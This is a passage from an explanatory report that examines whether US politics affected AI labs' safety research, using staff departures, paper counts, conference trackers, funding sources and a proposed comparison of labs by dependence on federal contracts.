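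Independent researchers sometimes infer staff numbers from a lab's research agenda and papers instead. Their estimates tend to miss people who work on safety only part of the time. If a lab stopped publishing, it would also appear to have lost staff, even if nobody had left.

### Team closures and departures

OpenAI closed two safety teams in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The better-known one, the Superalignment team, studied how to control AI systems more capable than people and was closed in May. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned and complained publicly that products had taken priority over safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI closed the other, its AGI Readiness team, in October, shortly before the election. Its head, Miles Brundage, left because he wanted more freedom to publish.

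OpenAI closed another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, a year into Trump's term, and called the change a routine reorganization. The team had worked on keeping the company faithful to its stated mission, which is different from technical safety research. According to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), the team had seven members, and its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist". He now studies how AI will change the world.

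Intelligibberish also reports that OpenAI fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI has denied that it fired her for her objections. Even if it did, the firing would be a poor example of a lab giving in to a Republican administration, because many social conservatives would have agreed with her.

Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in the same month. He wrote in his resignation letter that he had found it hard "to truly let our values govern our actions". He could have meant commercial pressure, political pressure or an ordinary disagreement with colleagues. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, specifically blamed the race between companies.

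None of these people publicly gave party politics as a reason for leaving. Leike's complaint about products and Coxon's about competition both fit the incentives view. But departing staff may not know every cause. For example, a researcher whose team loses computing power might never hear that an executive was worried about a federal contract.

The dates don't suggest that the change of president caused the closures. OpenAI closed two teams in the last year of Biden's term and one in the second year of Trump's. Anthropic reassigned engineers to safety-related work while the administration was in open conflict with the company.

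### Papers from each lab

The Future of Life Institute also counts technical papers relevant to extreme risks. It includes work on interpretability, oversight and dangerous abilities, but excludes system cards and research on hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make. These are its figures for the American labs:

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
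| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts show no general decline in safety publishing after Trump took office. At the pace of early 2026, Anthropic would publish about 19 papers that year, Google DeepMind 17, OpenAI 12 and Meta 7. Anthropic had the worst relations with the White House and published the most. Google DeepMind's decline between 2023 and 2025 began under Biden.

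The numbers are so small that one busy team could reverse a trend. Papers appear months after the work begins, so some 2025 papers reflect decisions managers made in 2024. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute's staff then extended it. Part of Anthropic's increase could come from the staff defining safety more broadly than he did.

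### What share of a lab's research is about safety

Another analysis classified 59 posts on OpenAI's research blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. Gemini, a language model, estimated from the titles alone how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then estimated how each lab's share of safety research had changed over time.

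The share of papers about safety rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. It fell clearly at Anthropic, where the number of safety papers increased but the number of other papers increased faster. Anthropic may have started to publish more about its products.

The analysis also left out much of Anthropic's safety work because the author collected posts only from the main research page. Anthropic publishes many safety findings on a separate alignment blog, including its studies of how to detect when a model is lying. A reader listed more than a dozen missing posts. Google DeepMind's share has a different problem, because its index includes a lot of scientific research unrelated to chatbots.

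Unpublished research distorts all three figures. Labs rarely publish work that would help a competitor improve its models, but they have less commercial reason to hide safety work. A lab that kept all its capabilities research secret could therefore appear to do only safety research. But safety researchers at Google DeepMind had told the author that getting resources or permission to publish was harder there. Unpublished safety work would make the company's safety share look too low.

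### Safety research at the main conferences

A much larger tracker covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted between 2019 and 2026. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as frontier-model safety, reliability, fairness, or general capabilities.

The number of safety papers grew from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even without NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place that year. Their share of all accepted papers was 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026. Trump's return to office evidently did not discourage the field as a whole from studying safety.

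The tracker also searched papers for links to known safety groups and funders, including the labs. Among the 954 papers from 2026 with retrievable full text, it found such a link in 150, or 16%, compared with 5 of 9, or 56%, in 2019. Papers with a link had therefore increased thirtyfold, while those without one had increased about 200-fold, from 4 to 804. By the tracker's own estimate, the search misses about a tenth of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the change.

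Growth in the number of safety papers at conferences is poor evidence of what happens inside AI labs. Most of the authors work elsewhere, many of them outside the United States, and researchers at a university in Singapore or Zurich have little reason to care what Republicans think of AI safety. Conference counts also leave out reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Out of 2,328 safety papers, the tracker found only nine on AI control, the study of how to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

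### What had already changed before 2025

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from before most of the administration's AI policies. The researchers, based mainly at the Social Science Research Council, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "alignment", then had a language model check the matches, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

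Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half a paper. This lowered the companies' count of safety and reliability papers from 383 to 255, and it keeps a lab from looking productive just because its staff join other people's projects.

The companies increasingly concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. Their interest in ethics and bias had declined, and universities did most of that research. Strauss and colleagues attribute the labs' priorities to commercial incentives and to the influence of people who worry about existential risk. Conservatives often object to research on bias, but the decline predates Trump's order against "woke AI", which he signed four months after the data end.

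They also found that Google DeepMind published much less research on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and mentioned reports that the company was holding work back for competitive reasons. A further fall in 2025 could therefore continue an older trend.

The study's data also have gaps. The main database contained no papers from Anthropic, so the researchers collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites, but they didn't do the same for Meta. They also appear to have missed an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which matters because they measured each lab's influence by citations.

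### What a small count can detect

Suppose a researcher divides OpenAI's 59 blog posts into two periods of about 30 each and asks whether the share about safety changed. If the share is close to half, the smallest change she could reliably detect is:

smallest change = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.36

As in the polling example, 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real change of about 36 percentage points in the safety share, for example from 10 of 30 posts to 21 of 30. She would miss a change of 25 points about half the time and a change of 10 points nearly nine times in ten.

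Reliably detecting a 10-point change would require about 390 posts in each period. OpenAI published about six a year, so each period would have to last more than 60 years.

Comparing the posts under different presidents is even harder. They run from 2016 to 2025, so splitting them at Trump's second inauguration would leave only one year of posts in the later group. Even if OpenAI had moved a quarter of its published research away from safety in response to politics, this analysis would probably not detect the change.

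The conference tracker covers about 12,000 papers a year, enough to detect a change of one percentage point, but only in the field as a whole.

### Government grants and private donors

Federal grants matter more to universities than to labs. In April 2025, the National Science Foundation announced that it would no longer fund research meant to combat misinformation, and it cancelled grants on diversity. The cuts did not target research on catastrophic risk. But universities were by then doing most of the research on bias in AI, which companies had neglected, and cuts like these could slow it. Any effect on labs would come later, through fewer trained graduates to hire or less criticism of their products.

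Donors could have a more direct effect on catastrophic-risk research because one funder dominates it. In the conference tracker, 120 papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, while only 10 acknowledged the next most common philanthropic funder. Coefficient Giving's main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who has given heavily to Democrats, and his wife, Cari Tuna. If they decided that safety research had become too partisan to fund, many small groups would struggle.

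Even so, the 120 papers are about 5% of the safety papers in the tracker, so most conference research would continue. The donors whom Garrison Lovely tried to reassure were mainly worried about funding political groups, and a grant to study a model's internals is unlikely to provoke anyone.

Labs also fund outside researchers, according to the Future of Life Institute. In February 2026, OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind's safety research fund distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year, which is comparable to the $10 million Congress gives the American government's testing center. Anthropic pays for a four-month fellowship in which its staff supervise new researchers. The Future of Life Institute found no similar programs at Meta or xAI.

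If politics drove away public money, independent researchers would depend more on the labs they are supposed to check. Even if no executive asked them to, they might avoid a topic that embarrassed their funder.

### Recruitment

A lab's reputation affects whom it can hire. In May 2024, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given the board misleading information about safety. Lazzaro (2024) thought that growing distrust of Altman might be helping Anthropic attract researchers. Those researchers would have been reacting to doubts about Altman's honesty and concerns about safety rather than to party politics.

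By 2026, OpenAI employees were also warning that Greg Brockman's political donations could drive staff to leave for Anthropic. If safety researchers moved for that reason, the total amount of safety research might stay the same, with a larger share of it done at Anthropic. Their departure would still matter if OpenAI then tested its own models less well.

Politics could even increase the labs' safety staff. The White House quickly removed Collin Burns from the government's testing center, and researchers who remember that may stay at a lab. The government would then have fewer experts to check the labs' claims for the public.

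### Researchers' choice of words and topics

Researchers can respond to politics by changing their vocabulary. Federal officials had removed "AI safety" from the skills they wanted from their scientific partners, so a team that hoped for a government partnership might describe a safety experiment as security research without changing its methods or findings.

Automated counts can register a change in wording as a change in research. A model that classifies papers by title alone might label "Safety tests for biological risk" as safety work and "Measuring biological knowledge in language models" as capabilities work. Strauss and colleagues would have caught a change from "safety" to "security", because both words were on their list. They could have missed a paper that replaced "fairness" with "performance across groups".

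Counts of safety papers can also overstate the field's growth. As safety research becomes fashionable, more authors have a reason to use the word "safety" in their abstracts, and some of the growth at conferences may be work they would once have called robustness.

A real change of topic is harder to hide, but detecting one still requires a baseline. A review of 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 found little or nothing on several subjects, including safety among groups of interacting AI systems and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them. These gaps existed before the administration took office, but a critic who noticed them in 2026 might blame it for them.

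The clearest new topic since then is political bias. OpenAI and Anthropic both published evaluations of it in late 2025. Neither company has said who did the evaluations or what those employees would otherwise have done, so we don't know whether the evaluations took people away from other safety work.

### A study of labs and federal contracts

A better study would compare labs that depend on federal contracts with labs that don't. If fear of the administration weakens safety work, the most dependent labs should cut it most. Researchers could do much of this with public information:

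1. **Measure dependence before the main dispute.** For each lab, divide its federal revenue in 2025 by its total revenue. A $200 million contract is 20% of the revenue of a lab that earns $1 billion a year, but 1% for a lab that earns $20 billion.
2. **Count safety jobs and papers every three months.** Epoch AI, a research organization, keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI and a database of AI companies' staff, revenue and computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Someone would have to collect postings from the other labs.
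3. **Hide the labels.** People who don't know the lab or the date should classify each job and paper, with words such as "safety" and "security" removed. A change of vocabulary would then not look like a change of work.
4. **Compare the labs before and after a political event.** One candidate is Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order of January 9, 2026, on "any lawful use" clauses.

Suppose safety jobs fall from 10% to 6% of postings at a lab that depends on federal business, and from 10% to 8% at a lab with almost none. Both shares fell by at least two points, perhaps because of competition. Federal pressure might explain the further two-point drop at the dependent lab.

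Sales hiring could produce a similar result. Epoch AI found that over about a year, sales and related jobs grew from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. If a lab with 100 open roles, 10 in safety and 17 in sales, added 20 sales roles and changed nothing else, sales would rise to 31% of open roles and safety would fall from 10% to about 8%. Researchers should therefore report the number of safety jobs as well as their share.

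Dependence on contracts is also partly a result of a lab's safety policy. Anthropic lost federal business because it refused to drop two restrictions. If dependence were measured after that dispute, the lab with the strictest terms would have few contracts, which could be misread as evidence that contracts make labs careless. Measuring dependence in 2025 reduces this problem, though labs may already have chosen their customers to suit their policies.

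The incidents of summer 2026 are another confounder, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have hired safety staff in response. A study could end its data in June, before the first disclosure, but that would leave less than six months of data after Hegseth's order.

Some labs' dependence on the government is hard to measure because of who owns them. Google DeepMind belongs to a company that also sells cloud services to the government. SpaceX, which depends heavily on federal launch contracts, bought xAI in February 2026, so xAI's dependence rose for reasons unrelated to its models. xAI had published no safety papers that met the Future of Life Institute's definition, so its output could not fall. Dependence is also hard to measure because some defense contracts are secret and others reach a lab through another contractor.

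The comparison would include only five large American labs. Even if the two most dependent labs showed the two largest falls in safety work, that pattern would appear by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two labs from five. The usual limit for a statistically significant result is one in twenty. To learn more, researchers would have to ask the managers who set safety budgets what they discussed when they made a cut, including whether anyone mentioned a federal contract.
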